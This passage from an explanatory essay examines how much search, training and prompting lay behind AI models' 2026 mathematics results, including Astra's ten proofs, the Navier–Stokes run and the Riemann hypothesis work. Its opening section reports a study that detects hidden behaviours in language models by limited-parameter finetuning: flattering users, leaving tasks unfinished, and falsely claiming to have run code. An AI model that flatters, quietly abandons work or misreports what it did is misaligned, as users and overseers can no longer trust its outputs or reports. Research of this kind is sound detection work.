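A control also needs room to improve. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct already succeeded in 97% of the noughts-and-crosses games, so its results could not show how much one demonstration would help a model that played badly. A control much smaller than the model under test may also improve less from the same example because of its size. The best control is a copy of the same model that differs only in the hidden ability.

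Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, built five pairs of models to study hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or leaving tasks unfinished. One model in each pair showed the behaviour only in special circumstances, and the other never did. Ten prompting methods failed to distinguish them. The researchers then trained both models on open examples of the behaviour, letting only 5% of the weights change. In all five pairs, the model with the hidden behaviour came to show it more strongly than the other model did.

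They also compared three behaviours in the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. An earlier search had found prompts that made it claim to have run code when it had not, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. Training only 5% of the trainable weights produced 64% of the effect of full training for the false claims and 0% for the other two behaviours.

These differences disappeared when training could change too many weights, because the controls also learned the behaviour, and when it could change too few, because neither model learned anything. The comparison therefore depends on the strength of the training. Kane and colleagues also studied behaviours that any of these models could produce if asked. They did not test whether light training can distinguish a model that has a difficult skill, such as proving a theorem, from one that lacks it.

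## OpenAI's ten proofs of August 2026 and their repetition with a released model

The experiments on hidden skills used a control model to measure how much of a gain the training could explain. OpenAI announced its mathematical results of May and August 2026 without such a control. A mathematician at Anthropic, a rival company, then supplied a rough one by giving the August problems to a model already on sale.

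### The unit distance result

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. A suitably rescaled grid gives n^(1 + C/log log n), where C is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that this would happen with any arrangement. In May 2026, OpenAI's *An OpenAI model has disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry* announced a counterexample from an internal model. The counterexample gives at least n^(1 + δ) pairs for infinitely many values of n, where δ is a fixed positive number. Will Sawin of Princeton University then showed that δ can be 0.014.

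Erdős's grid uses the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers. The model replaced them with richer number systems from algebraic number theory. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, the tools are not new. Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician who contributed to a companion paper, told the magazine that AI systems can explore difficult approaches for longer than mathematicians "without getting overwhelmed". Quanta Magazine calls the result the first historically significant proof from an AI model.

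OpenAI writes that the proof came from a general-purpose reasoning model that was not trained specifically for mathematics, scaffolded to search through proof strategies, or targeted at this problem. This account rules out training on variants of the target problem, as in AlphaProof, and training on a single problem, as in TTT-Discover.

The statement does not rule out training on similar problems. A general-purpose model may have had a great deal of reinforcement learning on mathematics, including problems in discrete geometry or other questions by Erdős. The statement would still be true if the training data happened to include close relatives of the unit distance problem. There is no evidence that it did, but OpenAI has not described the data.

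The number of attempts is also unclear. According to a footnote in the companion paper, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), the model generated the mathematics "in one shot" and people then improved the exposition with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. "In one shot" probably means a single response without human corrections, which doesn't rule out other responses that failed. After checking the proof, OpenAI measured how often its models solved this problem with different amounts of compute. But OpenAI had tried the model on a collection of Erdős problems, and the announcement doesn't give the size of the collection or the results on the rest.

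Anthropic employees soon reported that their Claude Mythos model could solve the problem too. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos reportedly solves OpenAI's landmark Erdős problem*, several isolated copies of the model worked on the problem, one copy summarised their approaches, and further copies continued independently from the summary. Mythos often took a different approach from OpenAI's model.

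### The ten results

On 1 August OpenAI published what it called "a selection of ten results" from an internal version of Astra, its next major model. The table follows the numbering in the accompanying paper, *Ten Advances in Mathematics and Theoretical Computer Science*. The last column shows which problems Anthropic's Fable solved in the repetition described below.

| No. | Problem | Astra's result | Fable within 24 hours |
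|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Packing equal balls in high dimensions | A lower limit on the possible density | – |
| 2 | Binary and spherical codes | Exponentially tighter limits on their size | – |
| 3 | Non-sofic groups | A group that finite permutations cannot approximate | – |
| 4 | Connes's rigidity conjecture | Disproved | Solved |
| 5 | Arithmetic circuits | Higher minimum size for circuits and formulas that compute the permanent, a function of a matrix | Solved |
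| 6 | Quantum parallel repetition | The chance of winning every copy of a repeated quantum game falls exponentially | Solved |
| 7 | Closest vector problem | Even approximate solutions are hard to compute, up to a factor of n^(1/400) | Solved |
| 8 | Ehrhart's volume conjecture | Proved in every dimension | Solved |
| 9 | Multicolour Ramsey numbers | Faster growth than any exponential | – |
| 10 | Two conjectures about graphs that avoid given patterns | Both disproved | – |

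The previous general upper limit on the density of sphere packings in d dimensions was roughly 2^(−0.5991d), and nobody had improved the exponent since 1978. Astra's proof raises 0.5991 to 0.6044. In 1,000 dimensions, this lowers the limit by a factor of about 40, ignoring smaller terms.

Astra found the arguments, people used the model to prepare the manuscripts, and the model then wrote each proof in Lean. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the Lean files contain no "sorry", the keyword that marks a missing step. The dispute that followed was about what the proofs show about Astra, not whether they are correct.

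OpenAI also released *How the Ideas Came Together*, in which a model reconstructs the discoveries, including failed approaches, from Astra's original reasoning. For sphere packing, Astra tried to find the exact strength of a known method, measured by a number that turned out to be about 0.658. Its first approach could show only that the number was at least 0.583. The chapters on the closest vector problem and Ehrhart's conjecture also describe long detours. Astra went on to solve all of these problems, so the failed approaches give no information about the problems it never solved.

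### The price and the missing failures

OpenAI's announcement, also titled *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, gives roughly $2,000 as the price of the "total number of tokens needed to find solutions to these problems", at the public rates for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's leading released model at the time. The figure therefore covers all ten problems, or about $200 each on average. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, instead took OpenAI to have spent less than $2,000 on each problem. A single TTT-Discover run cost about $500.

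The $2,000 excludes training and the problems that Astra failed to solve, and it may also exclude failed attempts at the ten it solved. If OpenAI had trained Astra on variants of these problems beforehand, the final search would have needed no more tokens and perhaps fewer. The low price is therefore evidence that the successful searches were small, but it doesn't indicate whether there was targeted training.

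In posts collected by Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, OpenAI's Noam Brown wrote that the company had tried other major problems without success, but OpenAI did not say how many. Brown added that it had not spent much on each one and could have used far more compute. Il Foglio's *What can we learn from Astra’s results on the ten maths problems?* (2026) points out that the price of the ten successes is not the full cost of achieving them, because the number of attempts is unknown. The amount of human work that went into choosing the problems is also unknown.

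A rumoured figure of about 500 problems has circulated. A Mastodon post by theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes it from a mathematician's blog, which attributes it to "word on the math streets of SF". A writer for the newsletter *Understanding AI* guessed that Astra had solved at most 1% to 5% of the conjectures OpenAI tried. He assumed that OpenAI had probably tried all the open Erdős problems. Of the ten that the mathematician Thomas Bloom had named as his favourites, all but the unit distance problem were still unsolved. The rumour and the guess are compatible, but neither is an actual count.

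If the rumour were true and each failure had also cost $200, the whole search would have cost about $100,000, or $10,000 per solved problem, which would still be cheap for results of this kind. A 2% success rate wouldn't mean the proofs were luck, since a weak model could try all 500 problems and solve none. But a mathematician with a similar open problem should then expect about a 2% chance that Astra would solve it on the same budget. For its later benchmark, described in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Epoch AI fixed the problems and the budget in advance, which removed any doubt about how many problems were attempted.

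### Fable solves five of the ten

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had already used the company's Fable model to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, another well-known open problem. After OpenAI's announcement, he gave Fable the ten problems. Within 24 hours he reported solutions to five of them, numbers 4 to 8. He described the process as totally autonomous, with a generic prompt, no internet access and extra precautions against leaks.

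Fable was on sale before OpenAI published the proofs, so it couldn't have learned them in training. Alpöge also thought that the two models had found essentially the same argument for only one of the five, Ehrhart's conjecture, which makes the other four solutions hard to explain as copies.

Alpöge did not say in his announcement how many attempts were made or what they cost. He compared the set-up to the one behind his own unit distance announcement. If he meant the system that The Decoder describes, many copies of Fable may have worked on each problem and shared summaries, which could have used far more than $200 worth of tokens. The wording of the prompts also matters. For the circuit problem, finding how strong a bound can be proved is part of the discovery, so a prompt that named the bound would have revealed part of the result.

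Fable may be able to solve the five remaining problems, because Alpöge was reporting after only one day. Mowshowitz writes that Fable and Sol, in their ordinary chat interfaces, both later proved that non-sofic groups exist (problem 3). That would bring the released models' total to six. But OpenAI's proof was public by then, so this result is convincing only if the models could not have looked it up.

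Henry Yuen, who proved a weaker version of the quantum result in 2016, writes in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (2026) that he tried GPT-5.5 on the stronger version about a month before the announcement, and it made little progress. This suggests a real improvement between GPT-5.5 and the later models. But one researcher's trial of one problem is a weak comparison, particularly if OpenAI and Alpöge ran their models for longer.

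### Whether Astra was a step change

The mathematician Elliot Glazer took Alpöge's result as support for his suspicion that Astra was not a large advance over Sol. He thought that OpenAI had made "a concerted elicitation effort" and that Sol could have solved some of the problems. He thought the real jumps in autonomous mathematics came with Sol and with o3, an OpenAI model from 2025. Elicitation can mean choosing suitable problems and running the model on them systematically, so Glazer was not necessarily suggesting that OpenAI had trained Astra on these problems. Alpöge's result supports the claim about Sol only indirectly, because he tested Fable rather than Sol.

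Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, objected that OpenAI had no control group. In *Two critical updates re: Astra and mathematics*, he calls the ten proofs "a numerator without a denominator" and argues that Astra may be only an incremental advance on other recent models, though he still considers the proofs very impressive. He suggests that OpenAI's main achievement may have been identifying which open problems can be solved by this kind of search, and that many systems could solve them once they were identified. He also cited a report that OpenAI had not decided whether to call the model GPT-6 or GPT-5.7. The company chose GPT-6, but the name is weak evidence of whether the advance was large or small.

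Mowshowitz concludes instead that if Fable can solve these problems when asked, people had underrated Fable, and Astra's achievement is no smaller. He compares the case to Mythos and computer security, where other models can often find a flaw once someone points them to the right code, but are much worse at searching for flaws unaided. He agrees that OpenAI should have given Sol the same problems with a similar budget, and thinks outsiders can't yet tell whether Astra was a step change.

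The comparison with security fits only partly. In security, pointing a model to a few lines of code removes most of the search. In mathematics, the statement of an open problem doesn't change when someone solves it, so the later researcher's main advantage is knowing which problems are worth the effort.

### What five out of ten can show

The ten problems were not a neutral test, because OpenAI selected them after Astra had solved them. Problems that Fable could solve and Astra could not had no chance of being on the list. An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose OpenAI tried 500 problems, most of them hopeless for both models, and that the two models' successes on the rest are independent. With the same effort from each model, three very different situations would produce the same result on average:

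| | Fable is stronger | The models are equal | Astra is stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems within reach, out of 500 | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| Astra's chance of solving each of these | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| Fable's chance of solving each of these | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Problems Astra solves, out of 500 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Problems Fable solves, out of Astra's ten | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Problems Fable solves, out of 500 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
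| Problems Astra solves again, out of its own ten | 2.5 | 5 | 10 |

Fable could therefore score five out of ten whether it is weaker than Astra, equal to it or stronger. The last two rows would distinguish these cases, but filling them in requires running Fable on OpenAI's full list or rerunning Astra on its own ten problems. OpenAI has published neither the list nor a rerun.

In practice the effort was probably not the same. Someone who knows that an AI model can solve a problem has good reason to keep trying. Suppose Fable solves a suitable problem in 5% of attempts. It then has about an even chance of solving it within 14 attempts, so 140 attempts split evenly among ten suitable problems would yield about five solutions. Someone who didn't know which problems were suitable would need 7,000 attempts to search all 500 as thoroughly. With one attempt at each, Fable would solve only 5% of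 the suitable ones.

The prompt can also affect how hard the model tries. In a July 2026 post, Willison quotes the prompts that Anthropic researchers used to find weaknesses in encryption methods. One includes the complaint that models tend to consider such a problem impossible, "so they don't try". Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* reports that Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about graphs, after being told not to give up. Alpöge used a generic prompt, so Fable is less likely to have received special encouragement, but he knew that the ten problems were solvable when he decided to run them.

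Mowshowitz's conclusion about Fable holds despite these biases, because one valid proof shows that a model can solve a problem with some effort. The claim that Astra was only a small advance needs a fair comparison of success rates. Marcus is right that a control was missing. Giving Sol the ten problems would have been a cheap partial control, at about $2,000 if the average cost were the same.

*GPT-6 Astra: A new generation of intelligence*, which OpenAI published with the September release, reports scores that offer some support to both sides. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, Astra scored 97.6%, Fable 5 scored 87.8% and Sol scored 83.0%. Astra failed about one seventh as many problems as Sol. Astra also improved on Sol outside mathematics, scoring 64.6% on a set of scientific computing tasks, compared with Sol's 22.4%. On a broad index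 of abilities from the firm Artificial Analysis, however, Astra scored 61.2, barely above Sol's 60.9 and below Fable 5's 62.1. Whether Astra counts as a step change depends largely on which of these abilities one considers. The September model may also differ from the internal version that produced the ten proofs.

### Whether there was targeted training

Nobody has documented any targeted training behind the unit distance result or the ten proofs. OpenAI's August announcement doesn't discuss training. The company's May statement concerned one problem and an unnamed model, so we can't assume it applies to Astra and the other ten problems. The September release page mentions "targeted training", but only for professional work such as documents and slides.

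Some evidence suggests that targeted training was unnecessary. Fable solved five of the problems, four of them apparently by different arguments, and there is no sign that Anthropic had trained it on them. The ten problems also come from several distant fields, so training on variants of each would have been a large project, especially if OpenAI tried hundreds of others. The detours in Astra's reasoning suggest that it had not memorised the solutions, although a model trained on variants might take detours too. Both companies may still use research-level problems in general training, and some of those problems may resemble the ten.

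OpenAI could settle much of this by disclosing whether Astra's reinforcement learning included the ten problems or variants of them. It would need to explain how it searched for them, because filters often miss reworded problems. Dates would also help, because OpenAI can't have trained the model for the list if it fixed the weights before anyone drew up the list. Even then, well-known problems could still have been in the general training data.

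A full list of the problems tried, with the attempts and tokens spent on each, would let readers calculate Astra's success rate, and the prompts would show how much guidance it received. Running Sol on the same list with the same prompts and budget would show how far Astra had advanced beyond Sol, but not whether the improvement came from greater general ability or from training on more problems like these.

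## Navier–Stokes, the Riemann hypothesis and the 4,000-problem run: does more search succeed?

After the August proofs, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed more about the effort behind some of their results. In September 2026 OpenAI settled the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluids, using about 10,000 AI agents at once. In October it published 372 results from a run on about 4,000 open problems. Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis in the summer, but Levent Alpöge proved it with Claude's help in November. Other things changed besides the amount of search, so search alone may not explain these successes. The expected gain from extra search alone depends on how success rates vary from problem to problem.

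### How quickly more attempts solve more problems

If each of N independent attempts at a problem succeeds with probability p, the formula for pass@k implies that they all fail with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. Doubling N squares this probability, so repeated attempts soon make at least one success likely. With a success rate of one in 1,000, the chance that every attempt fails drops from 37% after 1,000 attempts to 2% after 4,000.

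A collection of problems behaves differently, because the easy ones are solved first, leaving the harder ones. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured this with up to 10,000 attempts per problem. On a set of real software faults, one model solved 15.9% with one attempt per problem and 56% with 250. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explained that the chance of failure on each problem falls exponentially with more attempts, but the total share solved rises slowly because a few problems have tiny success rates.

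A Beta distribution describes this well. It is a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, with two shape numbers, a and b. The density at a success rate p is proportional to

p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1)

When a is near zero, many problems have success rates close to zero. Averaging the chance of failure over the whole collection gives the share still unsolved after N attempts at each problem:

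unsolved share = [Γ(a + b) ÷ Γ(b)] × [Γ(b + N) ÷ Γ(a + b + N)] ≈ [Γ(a + b) ÷ Γ(b)] × N^(−a)

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The approximation holds for large N because the problems still unsolved after N attempts are mostly those with success rates below about 1/N, and the share of problems below a limit this close to zero is proportional to the limit raised to the power a.

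Each doubling of attempts therefore solves a fixed fraction of what remains, 1 − 2^(−a):

| Shape a | Share of the remaining problems solved by doubling the attempts | Increase in attempts needed to halve the remainder |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7% | 1,024 times |
| 0.2 | 13% | 32 times |
| 0.3 | 19% | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 29% | 4 times |
| 1 | 50% | 2 times |

Newer data from experiments described earlier fit this pattern. When Qwen3-8B, before its test-time curriculum, went from eight attempts per problem to 64, each doubling solved 10% to 12% of the remaining problems on the three mathematics sets and about 5% on the two programming sets, giving values of a between 0.07 and 0.18. The 29 school problems in the experiment by Du and colleagues behaved more like a single problem, with each doubling from eight attempts to 32 solving more than half of those that remained. But that set included only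 problems the model got right after training, so hopeless ones had already been excluded.

A run of failures also lowers the expected chance that the next attempt will succeed. Among problems that have survived N attempts, the average success rate is a ÷ (a + b + N), or roughly a/N. With a = 0.3, a problem that has survived 1,000 attempts has about one chance in 3,300 of being solved on the next. The same reasoning applies to a single famous problem whose success rate is uncertain. With the same a, after N failures, another N attempts have about a 19% chance of solving it.

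These formulas assume that attempts are independent, that the model doesn't change, and that no problem has a success rate of exactly zero. If some problems do, the curve flattens.

### Training as a substitute for attempts

Suppose training multiplies the success rate on a problem by 1,000. As long as the new rate is still small,

(1 − 1,000p)ᴺ ≈ e^(−1,000pN) ≈ (1 − p)^(1,000N)

so one attempt by the trained model is worth 1,000 by the starting model. If the rate rises from one in a million to one in 1,000, for example, 1,000 attempts after training are worth a million before it. Across a collection with a = 0.3, multiplying every rate by 1,000 would solve about 87% of the problems that remained.

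Training before searching saves compute only if the problem is hard enough. Suppose the training uses as much compute as 100,000 attempts. For the one-in-a-million problem, training and then searching takes the equivalent of about 101,000 attempts on average, about a tenth of what search alone takes. If the starting model already succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, search alone takes 1,000 attempts on average, and the training is a waste. So training should save the most compute on the hardest problems, provided that easier variants or partial scores give the model something to learn from at first.

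A better general model, a newly published lemma or a good suggestion from a mathematician can also raise the success rate. If a problem is solved after a large search, the size of the search doesn't show how much any of these contributed.

### Navier–Stokes: 10,000 agents for 88 hours

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, treating a fluid as continuous rather than as individual molecules. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether smooth motion in three dimensions can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a prize of a million dollars.

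OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that such a breakdown can happen. In the solution, a smooth external force acts on a fluid that starts at rest. A vortex forms, spirals inwards and gets longer and thinner, and its speed grows without bound while its energy stays finite. Of the official problem's four versions, A and B state that the motion stays smooth, and C and D state that it can break down. OpenAI's system proved C and D and produced a Lean version of the proof.

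The campaign began on 1 September, after OpenAI heard rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems. The company had been training a new internal model since 28 August, and it set agents running on this model to work on all six open Millennium problems and a few others. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. They worked in groups and exchanged messages within each group. Different groups received different versions of the Navier–Stokes problem, so some tried to prove that the fluid's motion stays smooth and others tried to disprove it.

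OpenAI also gave the system some easier problems. One concerned the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity, the internal friction that smooths out a fluid's motion. In about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents found a breakdown in the Euler equations that occurs without any external force. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them the Euler solution. It used its programming agent, Codex, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them to the others. When a further trained version of the model became available, OpenAI switched the agents to it.

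A group of about 10,000 agents running at once found the proof on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents had started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check the Lean version. The work on Navier–Stokes took about 130 billion output tokens and 2.7 million messages between agents, and the whole campaign took about 300 billion tokens. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, prices the campaign at $15 million at Astra's public rates. The Navier–Stokes share would be about $6.5 million. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), OpenAI executives put the cost of solving the problem in the "millions of dollars".

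The search was enormous, but it was far from 10,000 independent attempts, because the agents shared results and could continue from each other's lemmas. Sharing can be far more efficient than starting afresh, although agents that read the same messages may also repeat the same mistakes. The Euler solution, the collected insights and the new version of the model almost certainly raised the success rate during the run as well. OpenAI reported no run with fewer agents, or with the same number of agents and none of this help. The result therefore shows that the whole procedure can solve a Millennium problem, but not whether 1,000 agents or the first version of the model would have succeeded.

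The only documented training during the campaign came with the change of model, and OpenAI did not describe what that training contained. It was part of a general training run that began before the campaign, and there is no evidence that OpenAI directed it at Navier–Stokes. The proof still came from both search and further training.

One solution out of six Millennium problems can't be treated as a success rate because the problems did not get equal effort. OpenAI moved agents away from the other five as soon as Navier–Stokes looked promising.

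### The dispute over unpublished work

The rumours that prompted the campaign concerned Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. Willison writes that the two had worked on related problems for almost a year, using Claude and Codex extensively, and had a breakthrough on 15 August. They had solved a version of the Euler problem with an external force, which is not a Millennium problem.

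Buckmaster's first concern is that OpenAI may have learned where to look from news of the work. Scientific American reports his allegation that OpenAI turned its attention to external forces, an often-ignored part of the Clay problem, after learning what the pair were doing. OpenAI says that it gave all four versions of the problem to its agents and turned to Navier–Stokes because of the Euler solution. Both accounts could be partly true, since OpenAI could have tried every version and still favoured one.

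However, the idea of using an external force was already public. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent several years constructing breakdowns with rough forces, and Alpöge and Buckmaster extended that work to smooth ones. An agent with a stored copy of the internet could have found the earlier papers without private information.

Buckmaster's second concern is that OpenAI's model may have been trained on his and Alpöge's drafts, all of which they had put into Codex. According to his account, which Willison quotes, he asked OpenAI whether the model had been trained on those sessions or had access to them. OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data. He asked again about training and got no answer. He doesn't claim to know whether OpenAI used the drafts.

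Scientific American reports that OpenAI denied all the allegations about the proof's origins. In its published reply, OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before its release, and that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. OpenAI says it "cannot rule out that de-identified data derived from their usage" helped to improve its models, but considers this unlikely. It also says that the proofs differ significantly and that even the Euler results differ, because the pair's version has an external force and OpenAI's does not.

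The reply rules out agents reading the drafts during the run, but not the model having been trained on them. The dates don't settle this, because the breakthrough came 13 days before OpenAI started training the new model. The different Euler result is evidence against copying, but the drafts could still have had a more general influence, such as a technique the model picked up from them. OpenAI could check by searching its training data for passages from the drafts and for reworded versions of the main steps.

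If the drafts did reach the training data, the model had some accidental exposure to work very close to the target problem, which could have affected the success rate much as targeted training would. If they did not, the rumour may still have mattered because it gave OpenAI reason to believe that a search could succeed, as Alpöge had when he gave Fable the August problems. Willison compares this to computer security, where a rumour of a flaw can now be enough for others to find it.

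### 4,000 problems, mostly with one agent each

A month later, on 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers, organised into 372 groups of results. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) gives the number of problems tried as about 4,000; the August announcement had included no such number. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes the results to the internal model behind the Navier–Stokes proof and puts the average compute per result at roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

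The run produced results on 372 of 4,000 problems, a success rate of 9.3%, but not every result is a full solution. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and has solved special cases of another 27%. That puts the rate of full solutions at about 5.9%. When they wrote, four days after the release, 42% of the results had a complete Lean proof, and OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14.

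The results include 90 of the 500 problems that AI models had ranked as most important. That is 18%, about twice the overall rate, so famous problems were not especially hard for the model. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples.

The three-hour average covers only the problems that yielded results. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that three hours means 1 to 20 million tokens, or $100 to $1,000. If each failure used as much compute as each success, the whole run used 4 to 80 billion tokens, and each result cost about $1,000 to $11,000 with the failures included. Even the higher total is less than a third of what OpenAI used in September. The run therefore produced hundreds of results from thousands of problems with less compute than the September run used on a few very hard ones. The two runs had different aims, though, and a Millennium problem may be worth more to mathematicians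 than many lesser results.

The October run also shows that the model did not need thousands of agents to do original mathematics. But it doesn't show how many more problems a larger budget would solve. That depends on a, and a single success rate can't determine it. Suppose, for the sake of illustration, that every problem got one attempt and that 9.3% of them fell. Two Beta distributions that both fit this figure give very different forecasts:

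| Attempts per problem | Solved if a = 0.1 | Solved if a = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 25% | 38% |
| 100 | 40% | 67% |
| 1,000 | 53% | 83% |

Both forecasts would be too high if many of the problems were unsolvable for the model at any budget. Running the same 4,000 problems with two or three different budgets would show which curve is more accurate.

Leech and colleagues point out that the rate is well below the 45% from an earlier OpenAI announcement. A success rate depends on the problems in the list as much as on the model, so the lower figure doesn't mean the model had become worse. The 4,000 problems may also include groups of related questions that one method can solve, so the 372 results may represent fewer separate successes than they seem to.

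Outsiders can't repeat the run, because OpenAI hasn't released the model. An advisory group of mathematicians had asked AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models, and TechSpot reports that OpenAI declined. OpenAI published the prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the results. Readers can check most of the proofs, but for the other results they can't check how much guidance the prompts contained.

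### The quasi-Riemann proof

The most important October result did not come from the standard procedure. It concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, the zeros are complex numbers with real parts between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis is the conjecture, made in 1859, that all these real parts equal 1/2.

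OpenAI's 199-page proof shows that no zero has a real part above 7/8 or, by symmetry, below 1/8. Mathematicians had previously excluded zeros only from a sliver at each edge of the critical strip, which narrows towards nothing. The result limits the error in the standard estimate for the number of primes below x to roughly x^(7/8), compared with roughly x^(1/2) under the full Riemann hypothesis. For x = 10²⁴, there are about 1.8 × 10²² primes, and the two limits are about 10²¹ and 10¹², ignoring smaller factors.

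The gap between those limits is huge, but Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University told Quanta Magazine that the vast majority of the hypothesis's consequences follow from the weaker result (*AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?*, 2026). Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology called the proof "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". The proof relied partly on techniques that Radziwiłł and Dunn had pioneered.

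Leech and colleagues report that, according to OpenAI's repository, this result did not come from the standard procedure. They infer that it used far more than three hours of compute. This is a reasonable guess, but the procedure could have differed in other ways, such as several agents working together, more human direction or a prompt containing earlier partial results.

If the search for the quasi-Riemann proof had been as large as the September search for Navier–Stokes, it would have added about 350 million tokens to the published average over 372 results, far above the estimated 1 to 20 million. So either OpenAI left the proof out of the average or the search was much smaller. In either case, the proof shouldn't count as an example of what one agent can do in three hours.

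### Claude's attempt in August

Claude's first reported attempt on the Riemann hypothesis was much smaller. Anthropic reported in August that Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, had asked an unreleased research version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. The model generated and tried 650 ideas, and none worked.

Sumner asked Claude to try again. This time it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed one another's work. Sumner mostly offered encouragement, such as "keep going". Over both sessions, Claude used 31 million output tokens, about 1/4,000 of the total for Navier–Stokes.

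Claude didn't prove the hypothesis in the second session either, but it improved a related result. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of the zeros have a real part of 1/2, and Claude raised this bound to 67.2%. It combined recent work by Aryan and by Baluyot, Goldston, Suriajaya and Turnage-Butterbaugh with a paper Bombieri published in 2000. Two of Anthropic's mathematicians, Alpöge and Ralph Furman, validated the argument, and Claude wrote a Lean version with another employee.

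The two sessions suggest that how a search is organised can matter more than how many ideas it covers. The first session tried hundreds of ideas and abandoned them all, while the second explored in much more depth. But the second session also received more encouragement, and one run of each is too few to compare them properly.

The result also wasn't the one Sumner had asked for. According to Scientific American's *No, AI didn’t just solve the thorniest problem in math*, the model quickly gave up on the hypothesis and turned to a similar-sounding question. A search that may stop at any interesting result nearby is much more likely to find something than a search for one particular proof. The improved bound is genuine mathematics, but Claude's attempt to prove the Riemann hypothesis failed.

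The new bound also did not bring a proof of the Riemann hypothesis much closer. It gives no information about where the other 32.8% of the zeros might be, and Anthropic did not expect the techniques to lead to a proof.

### The proof in November

On 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean, and dozens of people compiled it within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies that the statement and the proof are correct. Volunteers used two independent tools to confirm that the theorem matched Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, and ran the proof through several checkers written in different programming languages.

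Alpöge's announcement letter, quoted at length in Mowshowitz (2026), *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a collaboration. Alpöge had been trying to combine two ideas from a simplified setting, one of them new. He guided the work to a corresponding situation for the real problem, and Claude then supplied many of the steps. He writes, "This time Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

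His example concerns Stepanov's argument, which proves a version of the Riemann hypothesis with polynomials in place of whole numbers. It uses a function that vanishes many times over at the same points. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of this, so Alpöge and Claude looked for a substitute in chains of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over the numbers up to X, Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts, and Alpöge expected that length to astonish other mathematicians.

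Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argues that current AI could not have done this alone, because the proof needed months of extensive guidance from an exceptionally talented mathematician. The letter partly supports this. Alpöge chose the direction, and nobody has reported Claude proving the hypothesis from its statement alone. But the letter doesn't establish that Claude couldn't have found the direction with more time, and according to it, the model contributed central ideas as well as routine work.

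### What changed between August and November

Claude's name appears in both attempts, but almost everything else was different:

| | August attempt | November proof |
|---|---|---|
| Model | An unreleased research version of Claude | Claude, probably a newer version |
| Published ideas | Earlier work on the zeros | Also OpenAI's October results |
| Human guidance | Encouragement from a non-mathematician | Mathematical direction from a number theorist |
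| Time | Two sessions, one lasting a day and a half | About six weeks, by Alpöge's timeline |
| Compute | 31 million output tokens | Undisclosed, but probably much more |

The published ideas may have mattered a good deal. Alpöge's timeline starts with OpenAI's 6 October announcement about a "Stepanov determinant" and ends on 16 November with the generalised hypothesis, which covers a wider family of functions. He describes his proof as a descendant of Stepanov's argument, so the October work probably supplied a useful idea as well as encouragement. The quasi-Riemann proof, published the same day, had also shown that existing techniques could prove much more than mathematicians thought.

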